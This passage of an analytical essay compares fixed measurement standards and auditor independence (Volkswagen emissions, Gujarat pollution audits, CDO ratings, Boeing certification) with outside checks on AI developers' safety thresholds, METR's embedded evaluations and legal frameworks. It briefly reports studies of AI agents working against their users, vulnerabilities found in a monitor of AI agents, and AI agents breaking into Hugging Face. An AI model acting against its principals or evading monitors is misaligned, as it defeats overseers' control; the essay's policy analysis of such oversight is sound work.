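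The researchers published their findings in 2014, and regulators began asking questions. Volkswagen recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator retested them and found that emissions were still too high. In September 2015 the company admitted that its software detected when a car was being tested and fully turned on the emission controls only during tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software.

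Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have also had to pass a road test. The test must include town, country and motorway driving, but the route, weather and traffic can vary, so engineers can't tune a car for one known drive. But European governments came under pressure over the limit, and weeks after the scandal broke they agreed that cars could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre for a diesel instead of 80. They argued that carmakers needed time and that portable equipment was less precise. Regulators have since cut the multiple to 1.1 for new models.

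Roadside measurements in European cities have found much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from earlier ones, though fines and prosecutions probably contributed too. The same scandal also put pressure on carbon dioxide figures, but those still come from a laboratory. A more realistic laboratory test reduced the gap between official and real-world emissions to about 8% in 2018, but it had grown to 14% by 2022, the ICCT reported in 2024. The European Commission found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted about three and a half times their official figure, largely because the official calculation assumed that drivers would charge them far more often than they did.

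### What it costs to keep an anchor fixed

| Anchor | Who controls it | What depends on the result | What people can't know in advance | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAEP | Independent board and federal statisticians | Reputation | Questions and sample | Bridge studies |
| National Reference Test | Ofqual | Nothing for pupils or schools | Questions | Repeated questions |
| 1980s test norms | Commercial publishers | Reputation of schools and states | Little | New norms every five to seven years |
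| Output floor | Regulators and legislators | Capital a bank must hold | Nothing | Public rule-making |
| Road emissions test | Regulators | Permission to sell a car | Exact driving conditions | Public rule-making |

NAEP and the National Reference Test have lasted largely because nobody needs a good result on them. The stakes are high for the floor and the road test, so they need other protection. Regulators set the weights used in the floor, which leaves a bank much less to estimate. The road test varies too much for engineers to prepare for one particular drive. A yardstick can apparently stay fixed under high stakes if the people it measures have little power to influence the result, although the floor is too new to have proved this.

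When outsiders run a measure, it depends on somebody else's budget and politics, as NAEP's staff and Canada's banks have found. Low stakes protect a measure from pressure, but they also mean that nobody has to act on the results. NAEP could show that Mississippi's reading standard was low, but only Mississippi could raise it. Secret questions are hard to coach for, but the public has to trust the people who write them, and those people have to keep writing new ones. Bridge studies are expensive and slow. The extra analysis they require is one reason national results for pupils who took NAEP by March 2026 will not be available until 2027.

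The most serious risk with a fixed yardstick is that it measures the wrong thing. The output floor can require the same capital for a safe loan and a risky one if both fall into the same standard category, so a bank at the floor may prefer the risky loan because it pays more interest. Europe's old laboratory test stayed almost unchanged for two decades, but it became less and less informative because carmakers learned to do well on it without doing equally well on the road. Researchers discovered this only by comparing the test results with an independent measure, the fuel that drivers actually bought.

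## When do auditors resist the people they audit?

Carmakers had no influence over drivers' fuel records, but outside checks are rarely so independent, because the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that they knew of no market that worked any other way. They also ran the strongest test of an alternative, a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

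### When the factory hires the auditor

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons to sample its waste water and chimney gases. Under the court's safeguards, auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

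These rules didn't stop a trade in cheap, favourable reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have been doing the full work. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

Duflo and colleagues sent engineers from technical colleges to repeat the measurements at some of these plants. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors had placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, a range where a reading passes without looking suspiciously good. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings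 as compliant.

### What changed in the experiment

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
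- Engineers repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Rechecking one reading in five is enough to make repeated lying risky. If an auditor invents ten readings and each has a 20% chance of being rechecked, the chance that none is rechecked is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

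Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some false reporting continued, with auditors placing 39% of plants just under the limit for airborne particles, compared with 14% in the engineers' measurements.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system, so the improvement can't be due to more honest firms joining it.

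About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the difference was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped.

However, the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, from about 57% under the old system to less than three points higher under the new one, a difference that could be chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so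 less than 10% of the time. The regulator could learn from honest audits which plants broke the law, but a plant slightly over the limit still had little reason to clean up.

### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment can't show which part of the package mattered, because every plant in the new system got the whole package and the sample was too small to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can take the extra money without reporting more accurately. If plants still choose their auditors, they can pick a lenient one even when the auditors are paid centrally.

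Auditors probably became more truthful to earn bonuses for accuracy. Reported pollution had been falling at plants in the new system, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. However, the researchers had not randomised the timing, and the group of auditors in the new system also changed that year.

Tentative evidence also suggests that rechecks can help even when the plant still chooses and pays the auditor. Late in the second year, the engineers began rechecking readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors whose readings had recently been rechecked then reported more accurately at such plants, presumably because they realised they might be caught there too. This was a short-term response, and the researchers had not chosen all of these plants at random. Plants would still have had reason to prefer a lenient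 auditor the following year.

The new system cost roughly $1,300 per plant, and the researchers estimated the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300, though they described these figures as far from definitive. They also warned that the effect might fade if the engineers doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors. A company issuing a security chose and paid the agency that rated it. The ratings on collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, were among the worst failures of the 2008 financial crisis.

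A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) pools loans or bonds and sells claims on them in slices. Losses fall on the lowest slice first, so the top slice can earn the highest rating, AAA, even if the loans are risky. A rating agency uses a model to estimate how large the losses could be in a very rare bad case. If the estimate is 30%, the lower slices must absorb that much, and the remaining 70% can be rated AAA.

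Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the ratings that a large, unnamed agency gave 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 with the results of the agency's own model. Under the model, an average of 63.4% of a CDO qualified for an AAA rating, but the agency gave that rating to 75.5%. For a $1 billion CDO, the difference would be an extra $121 million of AAA-rated debt. By 2007 the average gap had reached 18.2 percentage points.

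The adjustments helped the weakest CDOs most. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, the agency raised the AAA share from 42.6% to 69.4%. In the fifth with the highest results, it added almost nothing.

The agency also departed from its published limit on the default risk of AAA slices. Before April 2007, 91.2% of AAA slices met only the looser limit for AA, the next rating down. After that, most new CDOs met the AAA limit, but the agency still judged older ones by the looser limit. Griffin and Tang found no announcement of a change, and the published limit had stayed the same since at least 2002, so anyone who followed only the published standard would have missed the problem. In the version of their paper published in 2012, they concluded that the average AAA slice had only enough protection for a BBB rating, three grades lower.

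### The agencies' defence

The agencies said that a committee decided each rating and could consider things the model left out, such as insurance or the CDO manager's experience. That is a reasonable way to use a model, but Griffin and Tang found that such factors explained very little of the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also had more downgrades later, whereas good judgement should have given the larger adjustments to safer CDOs.

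When the US Department of Justice threatened to sue over its 2007 ratings, Standard & Poor's (2013) replied that its analysts had acted in good faith. It pointed out that regulators and investors had also failed to foresee the housing collapse, and that it had downgraded hundreds of mortgage securities before the worst of the crisis. It said it had long barred analysts from negotiating fees and had not tied their pay to the ratings they gave.

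An unforeseen collapse can explain why a model underestimated losses, but it explains less well why an agency went beyond its model, usually in the issuer's favour. The rules on analysts' pay had the same gap as the safeguards in Gujarat, because the agency as a whole still needed issuers to choose it, and its staff knew this. In an internal email from June 2006, published among the exhibits of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, an employee warned that Moody's would give higher ratings on some loans, so issuers would be "less likely to ask for an S&P rating".

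Standard & Poor's also argued that another agency had independently given the same rating to every CDO the department had cited. A second rating should be reassuring if the two agencies work independently, but *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that agencies adjusted their ratings upwards when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. AAA slices rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. Two auditors who compete for the same client may therefore be no safer than one.

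None of this proves that the fees caused the generous ratings. Griffin and Tang could not rule out some unmeasured reason for the adjustments, and they had no CDOs rated by an investor-paid agency for comparison. Ratings of ordinary companies provide more direct evidence. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was larger where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

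Distance from customers may help even within one agency. Duflo and colleagues also cite a later study by Griffin and Tang, which found that one agency's surveillance team judged CDOs more accurately than its new-business team. Unlike the new-business team, the surveillance team did not have to win issuers' custom.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Regulators sometimes accept a much closer relationship between auditors and the companies they audit, as in aircraft certification. American aviation authorities have used private individuals to help inspect and test aircraft since the 1920s. In 2005 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a formal system for delegating this work to whole companies. Some Boeing employees check on the FAA's behalf that the company's designs comply with FAA rules.

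The case for delegation rests on expertise and staffing. The engineers who design a flight control system know it better than a visiting inspector can. The FAA also says that delegating routine checks frees its own staff for new technology and the most safety-critical questions. Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, reports that the FAA office mainly responsible for overseeing Boeing's airliners had about 40 employees. That was too few to repeat all of the company's engineering work. The FAA can also reverse a decision made on its behalf or withdraw the delegated authority. Flying became much safer during the decades the FAA used this system, though delegation may not be the reason.

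In 2015, before anything went badly wrong, the transport department's inspector general found that the FAA had no thorough way to work out how many staff it needed to oversee delegated work. Employee unions warned that the agency lacked the resources to expand delegation. But Congress generally wanted more delegation, and in October 2018 it told the FAA to reduce delays and make full use of its powers to delegate.

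Later that month, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia. A second crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two accidents killed 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor triggered new flight control software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017, so the 2018 law did not affect that decision.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by Democratic staff in 2020, blamed both Boeing and its regulator, the FAA. It described the FAA's oversight as "grossly insufficient" and the result of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. According to the aviation site AirInsight, the committee also found several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA "failed to disclose important information". In those cases, the FAA did not benefit from their expertise.

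The same investigation describes a case where independence didn't help. The FAA's technical experts worked for the government, and Boeing neither chose nor paid them. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), the committee found that FAA managers had overruled these experts "at the behest of Boeing". Managers may sometimes have good reasons to overrule a specialist, but a company that can't influence an auditor may still be able to influence the auditor's managers.

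Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee's staff took this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate, since two planes of a compliant model had crashed within five months. If the staff were right, even a careful auditor who checked only for compliance could have approved the plane.

### What the 2020 law changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. According to Elias, its main provisions bar companies from putting undue pressure on employees who do the FAA's work or giving them unrelated duties that interfere with it. They also require aircraft manufacturers to run formal systems for managing safety risks, and the FAA to review how pilots interact with automated controls.

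Under U.S. law, the FAA now approves or rejects the employees a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf. The manufacturer may appoint someone for up to 30 days while it waits for a decision, but only if the FAA is satisfied with its safeguards. Congress also deleted an earlier instruction to "delegate fully" certain functions to the manufacturer (amendment notes, *49 U.S.C. Chapter 447*). The law now protects direct communication between these employees and the FAA, and since 2024 it has required regular training in their professional duties and in how to report safety concerns (*49 U.S.C. § 44736*).

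These changes deal with some of the failures the committee found. An employee who can speak to the regulator directly depends less on a manager to pass on bad news. But the manufacturer still pays the people who check its designs. In Gujarat, by contrast, the researchers changed both who chose the auditor and who paid.

### The conditions that protect an auditor

The table compares the four arrangements. Its last column describes the system under which the FAA certified the 737 MAX.

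| | Ordinary Gujarat audit | New Gujarat audit | CDO rating | Boeing employee acting for the FAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The plant | A random draw | The issuer | Boeing |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The issuer | Boeing |
| Who can keep bad news quiet? | The plant, by not filing a report | The plant, by not filing a report | The issuer, by changing agency before the sale | Boeing, if its employee doesn't tell the FAA |
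| Who rechecks the work? | Almost nobody | Outside engineers | The agency itself | A small FAA office |
| Can the auditor change the standard? | No | No | Yes | No |

The evidence is strongest for preventing companies from both choosing and paying their own auditors. The Gujarat experiment changed who chose the auditors and who paid them at the same time, and the same audit firms behaved differently as a result. Letting a regulator veto the company's choice of auditor is a weaker protection, because the company still draws up the list of candidates and pays the auditor's salary.

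Rechecking also has good support, partly because it may work even where the company still hires the auditor. The recheck has to be done by someone who gains nothing from confirming the first result. The colleges that did the rechecks in Gujarat were not allowed to audit plants of this kind, so they had no future business to protect. Rechecking also works best on things that people can measure twice. Engineers can take a second water sample within days, but nobody could know for certain whether an AAA rating was right until the loans had had years to go bad. A capability threshold written in words is more like the rating in this respect.

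No case here isolates the effect of letting auditors publish, though several suggest it matters. About three in ten Gujarat plants filed no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues suspected that especially dirty plants were among them. A CDO issuer who disliked a proposed rating could pay a small fee to leave and try another agency. By contrast, the researchers who exposed Volkswagen published their road tests without needing the company's permission. At a minimum, an unwelcome finding has to reach someone who can act on it, and the audited company should not be able to prevent that.

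The 737 MAX is a reason to let auditors question a standard as well as check compliance with it, because checking compliance does little good if the rules miss the danger. But credit ratings show the risk of giving auditors control over the standard. The rating agencies wrote their own standards and decided when a CDO met them, much as banks did when they estimated their own risks, and at least one agency applied a looser standard than it published. Auditors could instead be allowed to report publicly that a standard is too weak or too strict, but not to relax it for a particular client. That would guard against both failures, but none of these studies tested it.

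## What outside checks do AI developers' thresholds face today?

California and the European Union can now fine AI developers that fail to follow their own safety frameworks, and New York will be able to from 1 January 2027. All three let the developer decide how capable a model must be before it counts as dangerous, as Congress let the states define "proficient".

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
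|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who sets the capability thresholds? | The developer | The developer | The developer, for four risks that the Code names |
| Who enforces? | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
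| Can the developer ease a threshold? | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, if it explains the change to the Commission |

SB 53 puts its main duties on companies that train very large models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous abilities and follow the frameworks that contain them. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before passing the bill.

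New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill that would have banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have let a court judge the danger for itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace much of it with text close to California's.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a company can show that it does so by following the Code of Practice. The Code covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Each company that signs it defines its own levels of risk and explains which ones it will accept. The Code goes further than the American laws by requiring signatories to have independent outsiders test their models, unless a model is about as safe as one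 they have already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified.

At the federal level, signatories of a White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic had also given Congress a draft bill, which leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law.

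### Why the laws reward vague promises

Like the No Child Left Behind Act, SB 53 sets a penalty for missing a standard but doesn't set the standard. Under SB 53, though, the company that pays the penalty also writes the standard. Congress also required every state to take part in a common test, NAEP, but the AI laws include no equivalent.

California requires an AI company to publish any material change to its framework and give reasons. The schools Act had no such requirement, so Oklahoma could change its scoring in 2024 and publish the results without mentioning the change. California's rule makes a rewritten threshold easy to spot, but it doesn't cover a change in how the company tests its models or handles uncertainty if the framework is loose enough to allow it.

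The penalty encourages loose wording. Suppose one company promises that its filters will block 99% of requests for help with weapons, and another promises "appropriate" filters. If both block 97%, the first has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't. A lawyer would therefore advise the first company to adopt the vaguer wording.

The strength of this incentive depends on the size of the fine. A company with worldwide turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion in Europe, and up to $1 million in California if the state counted one violation. The Californian fine is too small to change such a company's behavior, though a public finding that it had broken its own rules might.

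### One framework for the public and another for the regulator

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document to satisfy these laws, and kept their better-known frameworks as voluntary policies.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework takes much of its content from the company's voluntary framework. Its top level for cyberattacks has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold that Astra reached. But the two documents define catastrophe differently, and the legal one covers models used solely inside the company only "in some cases". It also covers harmful manipulation, because the European Code does, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework a year earlier. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no levels for it. The company "may" ask outside experts for their opinion, but the framework doesn't require it to.

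OpenAI's legal department determines which changes to this document are needed and oversees them. Any material change then goes to two boards or their committees, and OpenAI publishes a changelog within 30 days.

If OpenAI eased its voluntary threshold for cyberattacks but left the legal one unchanged, California could still hold it to the old wording. The legal document can therefore act as a backstop, but OpenAI chooses the threshold in it and can ease that too, then wait a month before telling anyone. To find out whether OpenAI's latest rewrite has eased anything, a reader will have to compare both documents with their earlier versions.

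Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its legal compliance framework now differ more than they used to. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary, says it uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense instead of a legal one, and leaves legal duties to separate documents. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, called the compliance framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If he is right, the law does little to limit the danger that worries Anthropic most, AI speeding up its own development before release. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the document as necessary for flexibility.

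There is a good case for having two frameworks, one voluntary and one enforced by law. If a state could fine Anthropic whenever it missed one of its ambitious safety goals, the company would set easier goals or none. The drawback is that no regulator enforces its most demanding promises, such as regular risk reports and outside reviews of them. A reader who knows that a developer has a strict framework and is subject to SB 53 could easily assume that the law enforces that framework.

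### What METR could see and what it could publish

Most outside review of developers' verdicts has come from METR, the nonprofit whose criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports appeared earlier. Developers give it access voluntarily, on terms that changed considerably during 2026.

In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents might work against the companies that use them. METR tested internal models, read their written reasoning and wrote a private report for each company. According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's announcement, the companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control over the rest. The veto mattered little that time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it says otherwise, no company held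 back anything important to its conclusions.

Other reviews that spring were narrower. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) criticised Anthropic's own argument, which the company supplied unredacted. A reviewer working from a company's argument can find flaws in it but is less likely to find a danger the company never thought of. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and, METR reports, found several new vulnerabilities.

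In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees access like its own staff's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have desks and company equipment, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, and can require redactions only in categories of sensitive information agreed beforehand. But Anthropic also decides whether a given fact belongs in one of those categories, so the agreed list protects METR less than it seems to.

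Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's largest study so far, a November assessment of the company's research. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, who held about fifteen interviews and examined data on computing power, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

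Much more was redacted from one study than the other, probably because they had different subjects. A company's rivals would like to know how fast its research is going and why. Redaction therefore most weakens outside checks on thresholds for AI research, where developers' own tests are also weakest.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but said this was no reason to keep it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

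### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

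METR's record suggests that these ties haven't made it timid. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, only free use of the models, and it has repeatedly criticised the company in public. METR wrote in its review of the February risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

The objection that embedded evaluators lack authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners, who work inside the institutions they oversee, but examiners work for a government that can demand documents and punish a bank for withholding them. If METR became too troublesome, Anthropic could end the arrangement with only some damage to its reputation. The company may be trying to fix this, since it aims to have a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to pay for them and guarantee their access.

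Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it was in early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into. Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Having more evaluators would make it harder for Anthropic to rely on one friendly opinion, unless it could hear what each was likely to conclude before choosing among them. Credit rating agencies failed partly because their clients could choose among them this way.

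### When Anthropic has to ask for a review

All of this goes beyond what Anthropic's policy requires. The policy calls for an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and if the public version also leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't meaningfully judge the report's conclusions.

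| | Public report nearly complete | Public report heavily redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic concludes the model has not crossed | No review required | No review required |
| Anthropic concludes the model has crossed | No review required | Review required |

The top right cell is the worrying one because the policy requires no outside review there. If a company wrongly concludes that its model is below the threshold and also withholds the evidence, nobody outside can correct the mistake. Anthropic's August report on automated research was roughly in that position, and METR reviewed it because Anthropic chose to allow it.

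Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can close this gap. Since April it has been able to request an outside review of any risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. Compulsory reviews have good terms. Reviewers see everything Anthropic can legally share, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They also say whether the redactions were reasonable and whether any relate to a disagreement. Anthropic separately commissions a yearly check on whether it followed its own procedures, but that check does not cover whether the company's conclusions were right.

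### Government testers

Governments have their own testers, chiefly Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In late 2024 the two, under earlier names, jointly published tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. Their advantages over a nonprofit are that taxpayers fund them, they don't need developers' business, and their staff can work with classified information about weapons, which OpenAI says is necessary to study nuclear risks fully.

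Government testers' access to unreleased models has rested on agreements with the developers, and a government that wants AI companies to invest in its country has reason to stay on good terms with them. Testers also normally report their findings and leave the company to decide whether a model has crossed its threshold.

Public and private testing overlap. METR is a partner of the British institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. At least one government unit runs evaluations using software that METR wrote, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

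### Yardsticks that several companies could share

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, may be AI's closest equivalent to NAEP. METR controls the measure and applies it to models from many companies, so no developer can make it easier. But it only works up to about 16 hours.

The horizon also depends on the choice of a 50% success rate. METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. Suppose the curve is p = 1 ÷ (1 + t/h), where p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person and h is the horizon. A model with a horizon of 16 hours would then succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks and 5% of 304-hour tasks. The first figure matters more to an employer, but 5% may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. METR has no tasks anywhere near 304 hours, so the 5% figure comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve, and a steeper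 curve would give a much lower one. METR has published research on how much such assumptions change its results.

Time horizons also come mostly from software tasks, so they bear on thresholds for AI research and cyberattacks but say little about biology.

The research group Epoch AI's capability index combines many tests into a single scale, much as England's reference test does for pupils who took different booklets. In a simple version, the odds that a model gets a question right depend on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty. Suppose model A gets 50% on an old test and model B gets 50% on a new, harder one. They have no test in common, but a third model took both and got 88% on the old test and 50% on the new one. Its log-odds on the old test are ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12), or about 2, compared with 0 for A, so it is two units ahead of A. It tied with B on the new test, so B is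 also two units ahead of A.

Because old and new tests overlap, the index can still be used after models score near the maximum on the old ones. It is also easy to distort. If the third model had seen some of the old questions in training and scored 95%, B would appear almost three units ahead of A, although neither had changed.

METR used Anthropic's version of this index in its November study. Bot Mutiny reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The estimate for Anthropic may be higher because its earlier models were better than their scores suggested, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, which falls within the confidence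 interval, so the index can't settle whether the company has crossed it, though it does limit what anyone can plausibly claim.

Ratings of the frameworks themselves measure what developers commit to. Repeating the study mentioned earlier, which scored 12 developers on their commitment to halt, would reveal whether a company had deleted that commitment, provided the raters kept the same criteria from year to year. A company could still keep the commitment and judge its models more leniently without affecting its score. Transparency ratings are even less informative about danger, since a company could earn full marks for openness about a dangerous model. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, awards a point because Anthropic described in general terms where its training data came from.

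These yardsticks are largely outside developers' control, as a good anchor should be, but none measures the abilities that most thresholds describe. They also lack the low stakes that protect NAEP. Companies advertise their scores and can prepare for public tests.

EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face raised another difficulty, that testers who want to repeat a result may need the model's weights as well as the same supporting software. Developers closely guard the weights, which are the numbers that make up the model.

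### How the outside checks compare

| Check | Who chooses the checker? | Who pays? | What can the developer keep from the public? | Can the checker criticise the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's team at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, with free use of Anthropic's models | Evidence in agreed categories | Yes |
| Review under Anthropic's policy | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Policy doesn't say | Confidential information | Yes |
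| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | Depends on the agreement | Yes |
| Enforcement of SB 53 | The state | Taxpayers | Trade secrets and security details | No, only whether the company followed it |

METR is more independent in how it is paid than auditors in Gujarat were under the ordinary system, or rating agencies were before 2008. But it is no more independent in how it was selected, since Anthropic invited it in. California's attorney general is the only checker here that a company can't choose or dismiss, but the law lets that office enforce only the threshold the company wrote.

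Nobody systematically rechecks any of this work the way engineers did in Gujarat. A second team couldn't repeat METR's November study, even with funding, because most of the evidence is redacted.

### Making a moved threshold visible

The simplest proposal would copy the bridge studies that NAEP uses when it changes a test. A developer that revised a threshold would judge its next few models under both the old and new wording and publish both results. After its July edit, for instance, Anthropic would have had to report whether its models met the April definition of a doubled pace of AI progress, which outsiders still can't determine. Matching results would show that the revision had made no practical difference so far, and the company would have to defend any mismatch in public.

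The developer could fudge the verdict under the old threshold, particularly if the wording was vague. An embedded evaluator could give that verdict instead. It already sees the evidence and would need to publish only a word or two, which would reveal little to rivals. The duty to report the verdict would need an end date, since models outgrow old tests. One year or two model generations might be enough.

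SB 53 lets a company publish a change to its thresholds or safeguard standards up to 30 days after making it. A stricter rule could let tougher ones take effect at once but apply easier ones only to models that start their final testing at least 60 days after the company announces the change. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before the standard applied to Claude Opus 4. Under the stricter rule, it would have had to meet the old standard, delay the model or admit that it fell short.

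*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that companies hand their private tests to outside organisations, which would run them on everyone's models and share the results without revealing the questions. Until such organisations exist, companies could agree on common methods and sign a joint report covering current and retired models. Including retired models would help detect drift, since a fall in an old model's score can only come from the test or how it was run. The proposal's precedent is Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested cars since 1997. Manufacturers take part voluntarily because buyers care about the ratings. It isn't clear that people choosing a chatbot would care as much about its score on a weapons test, or that a high score would put them off.

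Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of auditing, because companies' safety claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She would rather have outside investigators gather evidence and publish as much as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra works at METR, which six weeks later had to leave most of its best evidence out of a report. She had expected some redaction, but with that much missing, readers need the kind of trust she wanted to make unnecessary.

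A middle course is for developers to share more information with fewer people. METR has proposed levels of disclosure that let governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries see what the public can't, and Byrne has asked Anthropic for this kind of arrangement. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR also acknowledges that a duty to share bad news might discourage developers from looking for it. Any such duty would therefore have to come with a minimum amount of testing.

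The main argument against all fixed rules is that the science is too young for them. Anthropic found that listing the safeguards for future models in advance was "overly rigid", and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. It has defined its threshold for AI research four times since the start of 2025 and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If a law had fixed the first definition, regulators might now be enforcing a rule about entry-level researchers that hardly anyone thinks identifies the right danger, which is the sort of harm Europe's old emissions test did for two decades.

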